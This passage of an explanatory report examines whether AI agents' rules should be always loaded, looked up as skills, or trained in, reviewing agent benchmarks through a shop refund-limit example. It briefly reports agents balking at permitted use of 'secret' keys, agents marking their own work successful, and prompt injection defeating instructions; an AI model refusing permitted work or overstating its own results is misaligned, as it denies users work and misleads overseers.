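# Should an AI agent's rules always be in its context, be looked up when needed, or be trained in?

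## In what ways can a rule reach an agent?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool (a search, a database query, a payment), reads the result and decides what to do next. Companies use agents to write software and answer customers, and they want them to follow rules. Some rules come from the safety specification, in which the company that trained the model states how its models should behave and what they must not do. Others come from the operator, the business or person who deploys the agent.

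A rule can reach an agent in three ways. An always-loaded rule is in the model's context, in full, at every step. A looked-up rule is stored in a document, and enters the context only if the model opens or searches for that document. A trained-in rule is learned through changes to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), so the model follows the rule without needing its text.

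Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent that may not refund more than $100 without a supervisor's approval. This rule is organisation-specific, because no model could guess the $100 figure from general good sense. The agent has tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds and requesting approval. A customer writes that a $140 coffee grinder arrived cracked. The step that matters to the shop is the one where the agent either refunds the $140 or asks for approval first.

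### What the model sees at each step

A language model keeps nothing between calls except its weights. The software around it, called the harness, stores any other information that must carry over. Before each step, the harness assembles one long text, the context, and sends it to the model.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, calls its model. The harness sends the context to the model, which returns either a final message for the user or a request to run a tool. If the model returns a tool request, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the context and sends it all again. The loop ends when the model returns a final message, which may take hundreds of calls.

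Codex arranges the text in the model's context in a fixed order. The system message comes first, followed by the list of tools, the standing instructions, messages about permissions, the project's own instructions and the current folder, and finally the user's request. Most of these messages have a role that indicates how much weight the model should give them. From highest to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own earlier output).

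In the shop, the first call contains the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context), the tool descriptions and the customer's complaint. The model calls a tool to look up the order. The second call contains all of that plus the order record, and the model chooses between a refund and a request for approval. If the $100 limit is in the system prompt, both calls include it, but if it is in a document that the agent has not opened, the second call is the same as it would be if the shop had no limit.

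Every model has a maximum context size, which covers both what it reads and what it writes. When the text nears that limit, the harness compacts it by replacing older parts with a short summary, and the summary can leave out a rule.

Keeping a rule in context also costs money, because every call re-sends the whole history and the total amount of text sent grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. Caching reduces this cost. When the start of the new text exactly matches the old text, the provider reuses its earlier computation, and Bolin reports that the cost of running the model then grows linearly. A rule that stays unchanged at the start of the context therefore costs less than you would expect from its length. Editing early text mid-conversation loses this saving, so when permissions change, Codex adds a new message at the end instead of editing the old one.

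### Where a rule can enter

The most direct way to give an agent a rule is to put it in the system prompt. The shop writes its refund rule there, so the rule is present in every conversation, including the thousands about delivery times. According to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026), a guide to the company's coding agent, instructions in the system prompt carry more weight with the model than instructions in project files. Anthropic also warns that the more instructions an operator appends there, the less strictly the model follows them.

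Project files do a similar job for coding agents. The harness automatically finds these plain text files, called AGENTS.md for Codex and CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, and adds them to the context. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex searches from the project's top folder down to the one it is working in, takes at most one file from each, and joins them with the most specific last. It stops adding files at a combined 32 KiB unless the user raises the limit, so rules in files beyond that point don't reach the context. Claude Code adds CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic describes its contents as "context, not enforced configuration". Newer versions of Claude Code can also read AGENTS.md. A customer-service agent has no code folder, but its operator can get the same effect with a policy file that the harness adds at the start of every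 conversation.

Some project files load only when triggered. In Claude Code, a team can tie a rule to certain folders, and the harness adds the rule's text when the agent works with a matching file, without the model having to request it. The shop's harness could likewise insert the refund policy whenever an order lookup returns a total above $100.

A larger business may have hundreds of pages of policy in a searchable store. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes two ways to use such a store. Software can find passages related to the request and put them in the context before the model runs, or the agent can hold only file paths and links and load what it needs "just in time". With the second method, a rule reaches the context only if the agent decides to look. Anthropic says this method is slower, and that without good guidance the agent can chase dead ends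 or miss the passage that matters.

Finally, a rule can be trained into the model's weights. The shop could train a model further on example conversations in which every refund above $100 goes to a supervisor, and then leave the rule out of the context. If the limit rises to $150, the shop has to train the model again. Developers use training for general norms, such as honesty, that they want in every deployment.

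### How a skill opens in stages

The most common form of looked-up instruction in current products is the skill, a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, begins with a name and a short description. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* describes three levels of loading. The name and description go into the system prompt at startup and take about 100 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The body of SKILL.md, which can take up to 5,000 tokens, loads only when the agent opens it. Supporting files use no tokens until the agent reads them. The agent can also run a script in the folder without reading it, so that only the script's output enters the context.

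Here is how that might go in the shop:

1. At startup the context holds one line: "refunds: how to handle requests for money back".
2. The customer reports the cracked grinder and asks for a refund.
3. The agent judges that the line fits and opens SKILL.md. The $100 limit enters the context for the first time.
4. SKILL.md mentions a further file on gift cards. The customer paid by bank card, so the agent leaves it closed.
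5. The agent sends the $140 refund for approval.

Whether the agent sees the rule depends on step 3. If the customer had written only "it came broken, what can you do for me?", the agent might have treated the message as a complaint and offered a refund without opening the skill. The skill's author can reduce this risk by including "refunds over $100 need approval" in the description, which can be up to 1,024 characters long and, unlike the rest of the skill, is always loaded.

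*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). C is an applicability condition, a function that returns 1 or 0 depending on the agent's goal and what it observes. π is the policy the agent carries out, T is the condition for stopping, and R is the interface through which the agent calls the skill. In a folder-style skill, the model estimates C by comparing the request with the skill's description instead of running a programmed function, which is why OpenAI calls the description "effectively the model's decision boundary". The estimate is often wrong. In coding tests reported in Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, the agent never opened the relevant skill in 56% of cases.

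Developers accepted that risk because loading every skill in full would take too many tokens. The descriptions of a hundred skills need about 10,000 tokens. The full skills could need 500,000, two and a half times the 200,000-token context of some current models. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares a skill to a manual with a table of contents, then chapters, then an appendix, and calls the amount of material a skill can hold "effectively unbounded". Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025, and OpenAI's Codex builds on it.

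The other motive is attention. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, relates every token to every other, which makes n² pairs for n tokens. Anthropic reports that models' recall of details becomes gradually less accurate as the context fills. On this view, every paragraph about gift cards makes the $100 limit slightly harder for the model to use, even when there is plenty of room for both.

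The list of descriptions can grow too long. According to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, Codex caps it at roughly 2% of the context. For a 200,000-token model, that is 4,000 tokens, or about forty skills at 100 tokens each. If the list exceeds the cap, Codex first shortens the descriptions. For very large sets, it then warns the user and leaves some skills off the list, so the agent has little chance of opening them.

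### What Anthropic and OpenAI advise

Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code* and OpenAI's *Best practices* both advise operators to put short standing rules in the file that always loads and longer procedures in skills.

| Kind of instruction | Anthropic, for Claude Code | OpenAI, mainly for Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and response format | System prompt | System prompt |
| Conventions, "always" and "never" rules | CLAUDE.md, under 200 lines | AGENTS.md, short and accurate |
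| Procedures with several steps | Skill | Skill |
| Reference material for some tasks | Skill | Separate files that AGENTS.md points to |
| Limits that software enforces | Hooks and permission settings | Sandbox and approval settings |

For agents built on its programming interface, OpenAI says that safety boundaries and "Always do X" principles belong in the system prompt. Because a model may not open a skill when it should, OpenAI also advises operators who want more predictable behaviour to tell the model explicitly to use a particular skill. In the shop, that would be one line in the system prompt telling the agent to use the refunds skill for every compensation request.

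Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code* lists "never do X" rules among the things to put in CLAUDE.md, but its *Steering Claude Code* calls an instruction "the wrong tool" for anything that absolutely must not happen. Anthropic explains that a model follows such an instruction most of the time, but can fail in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or after a prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in something the agent reads). For a guarantee, it recommends a hook, a check that the harness runs at a fixed event and that can block a tool call before it happens. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the instruction is meant to guide the model and the hook to catch its failures. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* makes the same distinction for whole organisations, with compliance reminders in a centrally managed CLAUDE.md and bans on particular tools or commands in settings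 that the software enforces.

Following this advice, the shop would put the sentence about $100 in the system prompt, the steps for requesting approval in a skill, and a check on the amount in front of the payment tool. The advice is sensible engineering, but neither company reports compliance rates for it, so an operator cannot tell from it how much safer one place is than another.

### Presence, application and conduct without the rule

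A small identity helps to compare the places. Take only the cases in which the rule matters, here the customers who are asking for more than $100. Let p be the chance that the rule's text is in the context when the agent decides. Let a be the chance that the agent applies the rule when the text is there, and b the chance that it does the right thing when the text is missing. The text is either there or not, so

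chance of right conduct = p × a + (1 − p) × b

With invented numbers of p = 0.9, a = 0.95 and b = 0.5, the result is 0.855 + 0.05 = 0.905. Here, b = 0.5 means an agent that doesn't know the limit still asks a supervisor half the time, out of general caution about money. If it never asks, b = 0 and the result falls to 0.855. Out of 1,000 large refund requests, the shop would see 95 mistakes with b = 0.5 and 145 with b = 0.

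Always loading a rule is meant to bring p to 1. Training a norm in raises b, and general training in following instructions can raise a as well. When rules are looked up, the operator accepts a lower p for each rule in return for a smaller context, and hopes that a will stay high because the text is shorter and more relevant. For a skill, p is the product of the chances that the description made it onto the list, that the agent opened the file, and that the text was still in the context when the agent made its decision.

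Raising p by one percentage point raises the chance of right conduct by a − b percentage points, which is 0.45 of a point when b = 0.5 and 0.95 when b = 0. Delivery therefore matters most for rules a model cannot guess, like the refund limit, and least for norms it would follow anyway. Raising b by one point raises the chance of right conduct by only 1 − p points, or a tenth of a point at p = 0.9, but the gain is much larger if agents leave most documents unopened.

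The terms also vary together, which the formula doesn't show. An agent may open the refund policy mainly in obvious cases. The a measured on those cases then overstates how well the policy works, while the relevant b comes from the harder cases, where the agent tends not to open it. A shop that pastes all its policies into the system prompt gets p = 1 for each of them, but this may lower a for the refund policy.

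## Do agents consult guidance that is available but not shown to them?

Vercel, which develops the web framework Next.js, tested this on coding agents in January 2026. Next.js 16 had features too new to be in the models' training data, such as `'use cache'`, which stores the result of slow work for reuse, and `forbidden()`, which denies a visitor access to a page. An agent working from memory tends to write code for an older version, so it does badly on these features unless it reads the new documentation.

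Vercel's first set of tasks had some ambiguous prompts, some checks on how the agent had written the code instead of what the program did, and too many tasks on features the models already knew. Vercel fixed these faults, added tasks on the new features, and ran the revised tasks in four set-ups. In the table, "build" means the code compiles, "lint" is an automatic check for common mistakes, and "test" checks the program's behaviour.

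| What the agent had | Pass rate | Build | Lint | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% | 84% | 95% | 63% |
| A skill containing the documentation | 53% | 84% | 89% | 58% |
| The skill, plus an instruction to open it | 79% | 95% | 100% | 84% |
| An 8 KB index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vercel doesn't state how many tasks there were, but there were probably 19. Every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 19, and no smaller total fits them all. In February 2026, Liu wrote in *Building Next.js for an agentic future* that the Next.js team was expanding the set, and by March the public version had 21 tasks.

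The skill on its own did not improve the agent's results. The agent did not open it in 56% of cases, and passed slightly fewer behaviour tests than an agent with no documentation. Vercel suggests that an unused skill may be a distraction, but the difference was only one task out of 19.

The cases where the agent didn't open the skill can't explain the whole result, because it did open the skill in the other 44%. When instructed to open it, the agent did so more than 95% of the time and passed 79% of the tasks, which implies a pass rate of about 80% with the skill open. If it passed 80% of the tasks where it opened the skill and 53% of the rest, it would have passed 65% overall, but it passed only 53%. Perhaps it opened the skill mainly on tasks it could already do, or opened it too late. The 12-point gap could also be luck, since it amounts to only about two tasks.

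The wording of the instruction also mattered. When told "You MUST invoke the skill", the agent read the documentation first, copied its patterns and overlooked how the project was set up. It did better when told to explore the project first and then invoke the skill. In the `'use cache'` task, both agents wrote the page correctly, but only the one that explored first made a required change to the project's configuration file. This fragility worried Vercel's engineers and was part of the reason they tried an index instead.

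### What the winning set-up loaded

Vercel proposes three reasons why the index did better. The agent doesn't have to decide whether to look something up, because the information is already present. The information is there at every step, while a skill's text arrives only after the agent invokes the skill. And the agent doesn't have to choose when to look something up, so it can't do so at the wrong point in its work.

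But AGENTS.md contained only a compressed list of folders and file names, which Vercel had cut from about 40 KB to 8 KB without lowering the pass rate. The documentation itself was in a project folder, and the agent still had to decide to open the right file. The winning setup therefore combined an always-loaded index with documents that the agent looked up.

The index also came with an instruction that the unprompted skill lacked: "Prefer retrieval-led reasoning over pre-training-led reasoning", meaning that the agent should trust the documents over its memory. Vercel didn't test the index without this instruction, or the instruction without the index, so its results can't separate their effects. It also didn't test putting the full documentation in the context.

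The lead over the prompted skill is also less secure than 100% against 79% suggests. On 19 tasks it is a difference of four. If the two set-ups were equally good and four failures fell at random among 38 results, the chance of all four landing on the same side would be

2 × C(19,4) / C(38,4) = 2 × 3,876 / 73,815 ≈ 0.105

The evidence that the index beats a skill the agent is told to open is weak (p ≈ 0.1). The index beats a skill it isn't told to open by nine tasks, and chance is a poor explanation for that lead (p ≈ 0.001 on the same test).

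Vercel has since come to rely more on a pointer to the documentation and less on an index of it. In March 2026, Next.js (2026) began shipping its documentation inside the software package, with a short AGENTS.md instructing the agent to read the relevant page before coding because its training data is outdated. Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* gives results from that month for twelve combinations of model and harness on 21 tasks, with and without AGENTS.md. All twelve did better with the file, by 9 to 34 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 71% to 100%, and Kimi K2.5 from 19% to 52%. These runs did not include a skill for comparison. Next.js later retired the skills that held framework knowledge, but kept skills for multi-step procedures, such as moving an application to a new caching system.

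Vercel's evidence supports always loading a pointer to the guidance much more than it supports always loading the guidance itself. It also comes from one company's tasks, and probably from one agent, because The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents* reproduces a chart in which the winning column is labelled "Claude.md", the name of Claude Code's project file. The 56% figure will not hold for every model. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), recent models opened a skill in at least 93% of episodes, while in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none.

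This experiment also differs from the refund limit because the Next.js documents held technical facts, not rules of conduct. A fact about `forbidden()` helps the agent finish its task, while a rule of conduct often slows the task or prevents the agent from finishing it. An agent that looks things up to get the job done might look up facts reliably and still miss rules.

### Wix's 250 runs

*We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals*, published in May 2026 by the website-builder company Wix, reported less clear results. Wix's documentation team had agents build extensions with the company's command-line tools in some tasks and write scripts for its programming interface in others. Some agents could fetch the ordinary documentation, some got a version the team had corrected after studying earlier failures, and some had only Wix's skills and the tools packaged with them. The team ran each condition three times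 per task.

On the extension tasks, correcting the documentation raised completion from 67% to 87% and cut token use by 35%. In the direct comparison with skills, agents with the corrected documentation completed 85% of tasks, compared with 78% for agents with skills. On the programming-interface tasks, both groups completed 80%, but agents with documentation were 31% faster and those with skills used 29% fewer tokens.

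Wix's comparison removed the choice that made Vercel's skill fail, which was whether to open it. An agent with only skills has every reason to open them, so the comparison mostly measures how useful each kind of guidance is once the agent relies on it (a in the formula, not p). Errors made the skills less useful. One skill told the agent to build a component with a popular library, but the project used Wix's own system. The agent built the wrong version, found the mismatch and started again, using 94% more tokens than an agent with the corrected documentation. Another skill's code was missing a line, which led the agent to use 39% more tokens. Skills that matched the product saved 30–50% of the tokens.

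Wix also found that skills made agents "less curious". An agent with an official procedure stuck to it, even when an agent reading the general documentation had found a simpler route. An operator wants this behavior for a spending limit, provided the skill's copy of the limit is current. If the shop raises its limit to $150 in the main policy but forgets to update the skill, the agent will keep sending $140 refunds to a supervisor, and nothing will prompt it to check the main policy.

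The completion rates should be read with some caution because Wix asked each agent to evaluate its own work, and an agent that misunderstood the task could easily mark itself as successful. The token and time figures don't have this problem.

### When the agent must find the right skill first

Vercel's agent had one relevant skill. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the relevant skill is one among many. They collected 34,198 skills from open-source repositories and took 84 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark whose tasks come with skills that people wrote for them. Some of those skills nearly give the answer away. For example, the skills for a task about finding flood days at river gauges supply the data source, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days.

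Each model attempted each task three times in six settings. These are the pass rates for two of the models:

| Setting | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored skills, with an order to open them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Tailored skills, agent decides | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Tailored skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Agent searches the whole collection, tailored skills included | 40.1% | 26.7% |
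| Agent searches the collection without the tailored skills | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

With 84 tasks, the differences between neighbouring rows are not very reliable, but the overall decline is clear. Adding distractors even raised Qwen's score by two points. In the most realistic setting, Claude kept three points of a possible twenty-point gain from skills, and Qwen did slightly worse than with no skills.

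Part of the loss comes from skills the agent didn't open. When Claude could choose which skills to open, it opened all the tailored ones in 49% of runs, and in 31% when distractors were added. Yet leaving the choice to Claude lowered its score by only about four points. A capable agent can often work out a method it hasn't read, but it can't work out a rule such as a $100 limit.

Opening a skill also doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well. The third model, Kimi K2.5, opened at least one skill in 86% of runs when it could choose, compared with 62% for Claude. Telling it to open all the skills barely changed its pass rate, which was 38.5% with the instruction and 38.9% without it.

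The search also missed some skills. When Claude wrote and refined its own queries, the top five results contained 65.5% of the tailored skills, compared with 47% for a single search using the task description.

Specialised search software can do better. *SkillRet* (Kang, Cho and Kim, 2026) tested search models on 6,006 public skills, using 4,392 requests written by Claude Opus 4.6. The best off-the-shelf model placed 76% of the right skills in its top ten, and a model trained for the task placed 93%. Because many requests needed two or three skills, the top ten included every needed skill less often, for 62% of requests with the off-the-shelf model and 88% with the trained one.

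These requests were long, with a median of 170 words, but matching depended mostly on a few sentences. When Kang and colleagues masked the sentence that contributed most to each match, an ordinary search model's ranking score dropped by 23%. Masking three sentences cut it by 64%. Real users often leave such sentences out. For example, the customer with the broken grinder reports the fault but never mentions a refund.

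Finding the right skill also depends on how much of its text is visible. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier benchmark with 80,000 skills, search accuracy fell by 37–44 percentage points when the software could see only names and descriptions. An agent sees only these before it opens a skill.

Better search doesn't necessarily improve an agent's work. Kang and colleagues used a harness that inserted the text of up to three matching skills into Claude Code's context on 80 command-line tasks, so the agent didn't have to decide whether to consult them. The success rate was 65.8% with the skills and 65.5% without them, though each attempt with the skills cost about 10% less. In the formula, a − b was close to zero because Claude could already do most of what the skills described.

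### Why an agent may not look

An agent has good reason to look something up only if it has some sign that it lacks information. A model that learned an older version of Next.js can produce an answer to almost any question about Next.js, and nothing about the answer shows that it is out of date. Vercel likewise concluded from its experiment that agents often fail to recognise when they should search.

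Next.js now addresses this with a note in AGENTS.md, which warns that the version may differ from the model's training data and tells the agent where to read instead. The note opens with "This is NOT the Next.js you know" and contains no facts about the new features.

Agents have more trouble recognising when to look up organisation-specific rules, because the task often gives no sign that such a rule exists. An agent asked how many days a customer has to return a grinder can tell that it needs to find a number, but a request for a $140 refund doesn't reveal that the refund needs approval. Coding agents also get error messages when they call a function that doesn't exist, which gives them a reason to consult the documentation. The shop's agent gets no error if it refunds the $140 without approval, because the payment still succeeds. None of the experiments here tested rules of this kind,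 so agents may look them up less often than the measured trigger rates suggest.

Even when the agent can see a description that fits, it may not act on it while working on the task. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, ran three open-weight models on 82 SkillsBench tasks. The relevant skills were always installed, and only the number of irrelevant ones varied. The agents opened 73.6% of the relevant skills when there were no irrelevant ones, but 27.4% when there were 1,000. The share of runs in which they opened no skill rose from 9.3% to 51.6%. Mostly the agents stopped opening skills, and they rarely opened wrong ones in place of the right ones.

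The same models could still identify most of the skills they needed. When Liu, Chen and Zhang gave them the task and the full list of skills and asked only which were relevant, the models picked 73.9% of the right ones. The gap was largest for GLM-5, which picked 82.5% when it only had to choose but opened 20.9% when it also had to do the task.

Two tests on ten of the tasks help explain this. In one, the experimenters replaced the irrelevant skills' names, descriptions and file locations with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. The share of relevant skills that the agents opened rose from 18.6% to 63.9%, so the length of the list was not the main problem. Masking only the descriptions raised the share nearly as much. In the other test, the experimenters left the list intact and told the agent to consider skills before starting, which raised the share to 44.6%. One agent named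 three skills it planned to open but opened only the first.

Liu, Chen and Zhang suggest that each description works as a small conditional instruction to open a file if a certain situation arises. An agent with a thousand descriptions is therefore trying to follow a thousand instructions alongside the user's request. They inferred this from the agents' behaviour and did not examine the models' internal processing, but it fits the results. It also suggests a fix, choosing which files to open in a separate call to the model before the work starts. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, this raised the share of tasks that GLM-5 solved at least once in three attempts from 42.7% to 58.5%. Across the models, it reduced total token use by about 70%, because the agent no longer had the whole list in its context at every step.

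The separate call took a median of 19 seconds at that size, which a customer in a chat would notice. It also happens only once, at the start, so if the shop's customer first asks about delivery and then asks for a refund ten messages later, the selected guidance may not include the refund policy.

An operator who tracks only task success could easily miss this. On a smaller set of 37 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 81.3% of the relevant skills when no others were available and 30.9% when there were 1,000 others. The share of tasks it solved at least once in three attempts fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. An agent's failure to look up a refund limit would be even harder to notice, because exceeding the limit usually solves the customer's problem.

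The people who write skills are partly responsible when agents don't consult them. Lee and colleagues cite a survey in which 26.4% of the skills sampled from public repositories had no description of when to use them. According to mcp-methods' guide *Writing Effective Skills*, Anthropic warns skill authors that Claude tends to "undertrigger" skills. The guide recommends naming concrete situations and user phrases, with "a bit of pushiness". For the shop, the description would mention broken, late and missing goods as well as refunds.

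Even with better descriptions, agents may still miss too many documents when a task depends on several. Lee and colleagues calculate that if an agent opens each of four necessary skills with probability 0.6, independently, it opens all four only 13% of the time. In November 2026 they set out a plan for 20,400 trials, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in four harnesses, to test what changes how often agents open the skills they need. One condition removes the requested action from the prompt and leaves only the symptom. Others compare a general reminder to use skills with an order that names the skill, and check whether such orders also make agents open skills they don't need.

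## Does loading the full text from the start make agents follow it better?

If an operator puts the full text in the context before the agent starts, the operator no longer has to rely on the agent to open it. How much the agent's conduct improves then depends on the difference between a, how often it acts correctly with the text, and b, how often it acts correctly without it.

In *SKILL-USE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored whether agents opened a skill separately from whether they followed it. They took 79 real skills from GitHub and two earlier benchmarks and wrote 177 tasks for them in nine fields, from databases to business operations. They tried to score only requirements that an agent could not guess, so they gave a strong model each task without the skill and dropped any requirement it met anyway. For instance, a model may know that a web service should limit how many requests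 it accepts, but not that the skill sets the limit per user, at a particular threshold. Such requirements resemble the shop's $100 limit much more than Vercel's Next.js documentation did.

Each run gets three scores. Trigger, g, is 1 if the agent retrieved the skill and 0 if it did not. Compliance, C, is the weighted share of the skill's prescribed steps that the agent carried out, and Boundary, B, is the weighted share of its prohibitions that the agent respected. The combined score is

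SU = g × (0.7C + 0.3B)

The average of g corresponds to p, and the average of C in runs where the agent opened the skill corresponds roughly to a. The combined score has no b term because a run in which the agent never opened the skill scores zero, however well the agent behaved.

### Opening a skill and following it

Han and colleagues ran eight models in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. In this table, "steps followed" is the average Compliance in runs where the model opened the skill.

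| Model | Claude Code: opened | Claude Code: steps followed | Codex: opened | Codex: steps followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.2% | 0.625 | 96.6% | 0.490 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.6% | 0.606 | 83.6% | 0.626 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.0% | 0.638 | 88.1% | 0.626 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 83.3% | 0.592 | 86.4% | 0.497 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 44.6% | 0.590 | 68.4% | 0.304 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 33.7% | 0.576 | 70.6% | 0.529 |
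| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.4% | 0.588 | 65.0% | 0.571 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.4% | 0.638 | 70.6% | 0.599 |

Under Claude Code, the three strongest models opened the right skill on 94 to 97% of tasks, and four others on 32 to 45%. Once a skill was open, the two groups followed it about equally well. For example, GLM-5.1 opened only a third of the skills but followed those as closely as Claude Opus 4.8 did. No model scored above 0.638.

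For the strongest models, p is therefore only a small problem in this setting, and a is the larger one. Tasks had 4.8 skill-specific requirements on average, so an agent that meets 64% of them will often miss at least one. Agents did best on skills for file processing, databases and data science, which usually name a tool or a format, and worse on business analysis and software architecture, which call for open-ended planning. A refund limit is a very concrete rule, so a is probably higher for it than these averages.

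The harness changed both numbers. The four weakest models had higher trigger rates under Codex than under Claude Code, but GPT-5.5 followed far fewer steps under Codex. One possible cause is that Codex's instructions, quoted by Willison (2025), tell the model to open SKILL.md after deciding to use a skill and then "Read only enough to follow the workflow". A model that takes this literally could stop before it reaches a requirement near the end. Han and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the two harnesses also differed in other ways, including how many turns they allowed.

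Their results also allow an estimate of b. Over all its runs under Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a Compliance of 0.439. It opened 32.4% of the skills and scored 0.588 in those runs, so

0.439 = 0.324 × 0.588 + 0.676 × b

which gives b ≈ 0.37. The other three models that left most skills closed come out at 0.37 or 0.38. That is surprisingly high for requirements that a model supposedly couldn't guess. It means that an open skill went with only 20 to 27 more points of Compliance, and even this is a rough figure, because the agents chose which skills to open and may have chosen the easier tasks.

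Averaged over all runs, every model in both harnesses respected prohibitions (Boundary) more often than it completed steps (Compliance). But an agent can respect a prohibition by accident. The shop's agent can't exceed the refund limit if it never issues a refund. Kimi-K2.6 under Claude Code respected 46% of prohibitions in runs where it opened the skill, compared with 58% over all its runs, possibly because an agent that starts a procedure has more chances to break the procedure's rules.

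Security and compliance was the only category of skills in which agents obeyed the prohibitions less well than they followed the steps. It also had the lowest Boundary score of any category. This is worrying because prohibitions in security work are the nearest thing in the benchmark to a safety rule. An agent might run every scan that a security skill requires and then do something the skill forbids. The finding needs more data, though, because it covers one category under one harness and Boundary scores were noisy. When Han and colleagues had the same AI judge score the same runs three times, Boundary scores varied more than Compliance scores.

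### The same skill, preloaded and looked up

Han and colleagues then tested delivery directly by comparing paired Codex runs of the same task with the same model. In one run, the agent had to open the skill itself, as usual. In the other, the harness put the entire document into the initial instructions.

Preloading raised the combined score, mainly because it raised the trigger rate. Models that often left skills closed gained the most, while models that already opened nearly all of them gained almost nothing. Skills with obscure names, such as "moltbook-validator" and "tdd", benefited more than skills whose names contained obvious keywords, some of which did worse with preloading. When Han and colleagues compared only pairs of runs in which both triggered the skill, the scores with and without preloading were close. They conclude that preloading helps a model recognise that a skill is relevant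 but does little to make it follow the skill more closely.

In the shop, this would mean preloading the refund policy helps when a customer writes "it came broken, what can you do for me?" but changes little when a customer asks for a refund.

But it is unclear what counts as a trigger in the preloaded runs. The definition requires the agent to retrieve the skill, but a preloaded agent already has the text, and Han and colleagues give no separate rule for this case. If they applied the definition literally, an agent that followed the preloaded text perfectly without opening the file would score zero, and the higher trigger rate would mean that agents more often opened a file they had already seen. If they counted every preloaded run as triggered, the trigger rate rose by definition, and the combined score rose with it even where agents behaved the same.

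The combined score can exaggerate the benefit of preloading because it gives a zero to any run in which the agent didn't open the skill, even if the agent met some of the requirements. DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Codex opened the skill in 65% of its runs. If preloading made all its runs as good as those, its combined score would rise from 0.379 to 0.610, but its Compliance would rise only from 0.496 to 0.571. Most of the apparent gain would come from no longer giving a zero to the other runs, in which the agent had already met over a third of the requirements.

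Keeping only the pairs that triggered both times doesn't solve the problem, because it selects tasks on which the agent would have opened the skill unprompted. On those tasks, a seems to be about the same whether the text is preloaded or looked up. But operators preload a rule for the tasks on which the agent wouldn't have opened it, and there is no clean measurement of a for those. Agents may follow the text just as well there, or they may overlook it because nothing in the task seems to call for it, which is also why they wouldn't have opened it.

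### Measuring results instead of triggers

Nakasuji (2026, *Skill Blocks*) avoided the counting problem by comparing task results. Agents received the same skill either in full or as a short core with a tool for loading further sections. They mostly ran on a GitHub Copilot service that reported its model as GPT-5.5. The last column of the table shows how input tokens changed when agents loaded sections on demand. For the three benchmarks with many turns, re-sent tokens count as a tenth of a token each if the provider had cached them.

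| Benchmark | Success, full text | Success, sections on demand | Change in input |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (trivia questions) | 84.1% | 84.1% | +48.4% |
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 80.0% | 81.1% | −35.6% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 42 of 42 | 42 of 42 | −12.6% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 57 of 84 | 62 of 84 | −62.5% |
| SynthProc (artificial procedures) | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | −73.0% |

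The differences in success could all be due to chance. That doesn't prove the two methods equal, and on ScienceWorld a third method, in which the agent chose a reference file from a catalogue, succeeded in only 50 of 84 episodes. When Nakasuji repeated the ScienceWorld test with a service set to GPT-5.6, agents given the full text succeeded 52 times out of 90, while each of the three on-demand methods succeeded 58 to 60 times. If preloading helps agents use a text better, the effect is too small or too inconsistent to show up in these results.

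The costs differed much more. If pᵢ is the chance that the agent loads section i and sᵢ is that section's length, loading on demand saves roughly

Σ (1 − pᵢ)sᵢ − overhead

where the overhead comes from the extra calls and the description of the loading tool. In ScienceWorld, an episode usually needs one procedure out of 16, so most of the text stays out of the context. ALFWorld's procedures are short and always needed, and there was little to save. In SearchQA, Nakasuji had pushed the agent hard to load sections before answering, and the overhead exceeded the savings. When he gave it short summaries of every section instead, it loaded something for only 1.4% of questions, scored 84.5% and used 27% fewer tokens than with the full text. For a rule as short as the $100 limit, the summary can contain the whole rule.

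SynthProc shows that agents look things up reliably when they can't finish the task otherwise. Half of its steps need a key that the skill supplies, and every agent finished. The shop's payment tool requires no such key, so an agent can skip the lookup and still use it.

Full loading also did harm in one odd case on this benchmark. With the service set to GPT-5.6, the agent balked at using "secret" keys in 13 of 40 episodes when the whole library was in its context, and failed three of them. It completed all 40 when it loaded the operations one at a time. Nakasuji treats this as a flaw in the test and draws no conclusion about reliability from it.

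One argument for looking text up is that the agent then reads it closer to when it's needed. In *SkillJuror* (2026), researchers split skills into smaller files that agents opened as needed. The share of steps in which the agent used the skill doubled, from 5.4% to 10.8%, and the share of that use falling in the last part of a run rose from 8.5% to 15.5%. Using a text more often doesn't necessarily make an agent behave better, but it might matter for rules that apply late in a long task.

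### Preloading assumes that someone knows which text to load

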